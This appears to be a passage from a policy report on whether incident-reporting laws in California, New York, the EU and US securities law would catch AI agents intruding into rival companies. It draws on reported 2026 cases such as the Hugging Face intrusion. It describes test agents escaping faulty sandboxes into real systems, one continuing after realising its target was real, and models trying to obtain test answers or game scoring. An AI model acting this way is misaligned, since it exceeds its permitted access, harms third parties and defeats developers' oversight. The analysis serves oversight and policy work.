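| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developer to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | In force since December 2023 | Listed victim to investors | Four business days after judging the incident material |

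SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are the most powerful AI models, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among them. The Act also counts two other kinds of incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
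- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

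Sabotage of a rival would usually fall outside this definition. Suppose an employee tells an agent to corrupt a competitor's training data, and the competitor wastes $200 million of computing time. Nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, so the employer would not have to report it. Even damage of $2 billion might not count, because a person directed the attack and the Act covers cyberattacks only if they lack meaningful human oversight. The definition would more easily cover the same attack if the agent had done it by accident. A rival who stole or altered a model's weights would not trigger a report either, unless somebody was injured.

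It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion itself was a critical safety incident. It injured nobody, so the most relevant category is deception of the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability rather than disobedience. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely ignored its limits, and how much the episode added to catastrophic risk.

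New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers the same four kinds of incident, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, so it has the same gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, calls the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days.

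A shorter deadline would have helped in the Medicare case if the incident had been reportable. Counting from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. OpenAI sent its e-mail on 10 September. But neither law would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records. The reports also go to a state office rather than to the victim.

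Early reports are also likely to contain mistakes. Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* how Hugging Face later corrected its statements about the length of the intrusion and the data involved. On 30 July, it also corrected its earlier statement about a third party's role. A similar mistake could have done a lot of harm if the first report had named a rival as the culprit.

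In New York, developers must report an incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They don't have to report whether anyone instructed the model. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim could alert the state even if the developer didn't.

The European definition comes closer to covering sabotage. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A ruined training run might qualify as harm to property. The code of practice for developers of general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model and gives developers five days to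 make a first report. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

Another gap in the European rules is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover the internal model that carried out most of that intrusion. A company planning to attack a rival would have good reason to use an unreleased model, because it would have fewer safeguards and fewer outsiders could recognise it. California's rules partly address internal use by requiring developers to send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

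American securities law puts the duty to report on the victim. A listed company must disclose an unauthorised event that endangers its information systems or data if it judges the event material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, even if it does not know who was responsible or why. This is the only rule in the table under which a victim would have to disclose successful sabotage by an unknown rival. But it did not apply to Hugging Face, which was a private company at the time, and a large company may decide that losing a few weeks of training is not material. Banking associations asked the regulator in 2025 to repeal the rule, partly because they feared early disclosure helps attackers.

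### Voluntary promises and the channel with China

In September 2026 the largest American AI developers promised to allow more outside scrutiny. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

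The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor checking a company's controls might find an attack on a rival, but would need the right to read the instructions that staff gave to AI agents. The auditor would also need a duty to tell somebody outside the company, and without one could report the attack to directors who wanted to keep it quiet. Renault's whistleblowing procedure had the same weakness, because the plotters ran it.

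The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China on 25 September has a narrower use. It lets one government tell the other about an accident before the other concludes that it is under attack. This works only if the message reaches the right person in time. OpenAI's warning to Australia, a friendly country, took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

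### Telling an accident from an order

Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first had safeguards that blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. A victim that depends entirely on a competitor's models could be unable to investigate an intrusion.

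The logs also gave some idea of the agent's aims. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. That is evidence against an attempt to wreck the company's work. It is weaker evidence against espionage, because a spy would also be careful, and a victim can't see what instructions an intruder was given.

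The developer has the model's instructions and written reasoning, which can show whether a person chose the target, whether the model misunderstood its task, and whether it continued after recognising its mistake. In its three cases, Anthropic found that the instructions had described the task as a simulation without internet access. The written reasoning showed that one model realised it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, while another stopped once it realised this.

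Even with such records, investigators may disagree about an agent's motives. OpenAI (2026) said its models had been trying to obtain the solutions to their test. METR, which reviewed the incident with the safety research group Redwood Research, thought the models had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. Either explanation would make it unlikely that anyone ordered the models to attack Hugging Face.

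A developer's records have two serious weaknesses as evidence. First, the company chooses what to publish, so a guilty company could delete incriminating instructions or say it had found nothing. Second, it could arrange an "accident" without writing any such instructions, by giving an agent a difficult task, weak limits and a test environment with a deliberate gap. The innocent explanations given in 2026 have made an accident a more believable excuse.

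An investigator could instead look for a pattern in which organisations the agents reached. Agents that accidentally get out of faulty tests should reach many kinds of organisations, as they seem to have done in 2026, when the victims included a health statistics portal. If a developer's agents kept reaching its closest competitors, or if its engineers used what the agents had taken, the claim of an accident would be much harder to believe. Repeated incidents after clear warnings might show recklessness, but would not by themselves show intent to harm a rival.

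Insiders are the best witnesses to intent, since they may have heard the order. They supplied the decisive evidence about the Singapore crash and Stuxnet. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* counts among the law's main provisions. But these protect only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report catastrophic danger or violations of the Act. An engineer ordered to corrupt a rival's data might meet neither condition, and would then have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities.

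Outside auditors can check a developer's account if they can see enough of the records. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That covered the intrusion but left out the warnings of May and June and the Medicare case. Anthropic said it was discussing a broader review with METR, including access to all the transcripts from its incidents.

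Spot checks would probably miss a rare act. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six, and one who read 10,000 would have had about a 36 per cent chance. An auditor therefore needs software that searches every run, and somebody independent has to check that the company has handed over everything. Such access would also reveal how far the company's work had progressed, which rivals and foreign governments would like to know.

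An independent auditor with complete records and the freedom to interview staff would have the best chance of determining whether an intrusion was accidental or ordered. None of the reviews published in 2026 was based on that much access.

### Reasons to say nothing

Google did not announce its three intrusions when it learned of them. It told journalists that its model had stopped before doing further damage and that no public announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked. A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The decision is defensible if the harm was slight, but the public had to take Google's word for that. Google and Meta confirmed their cases only after journalists had reported them. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold,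 2026) reports that Meta was already investigating and promised a full account once it had the facts.

Disclosing an intrusion can expose a company to legal scrutiny. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents that might be relevant, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Such a request often comes before an investigation or a lawsuit. A competitor that had said nothing about a similar accident would have avoided the request, at least for a while.

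A company that had attacked a rival on purpose would have far more to hide. An honest report would amount to confessing to a crime, while failing to report would bring a penalty of at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A developer with the $65 billion in annualised revenue reported for Anthropic in July would earn $1 million in about eight minutes. Such a reporting duty will mostly produce reports from companies that have had an accident and are willing to admit it.

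Victims may prefer silence too, but a government office could accept confidential reports of unexplained failures and intrusions from any developer and compare them. Two companies that had each found traces of the same attacker could then learn that they had both been targeted, without either publicly accusing anyone. The office would still need the power to demand a suspect's records, since a guilty company would not volunteer them the way OpenAI did.
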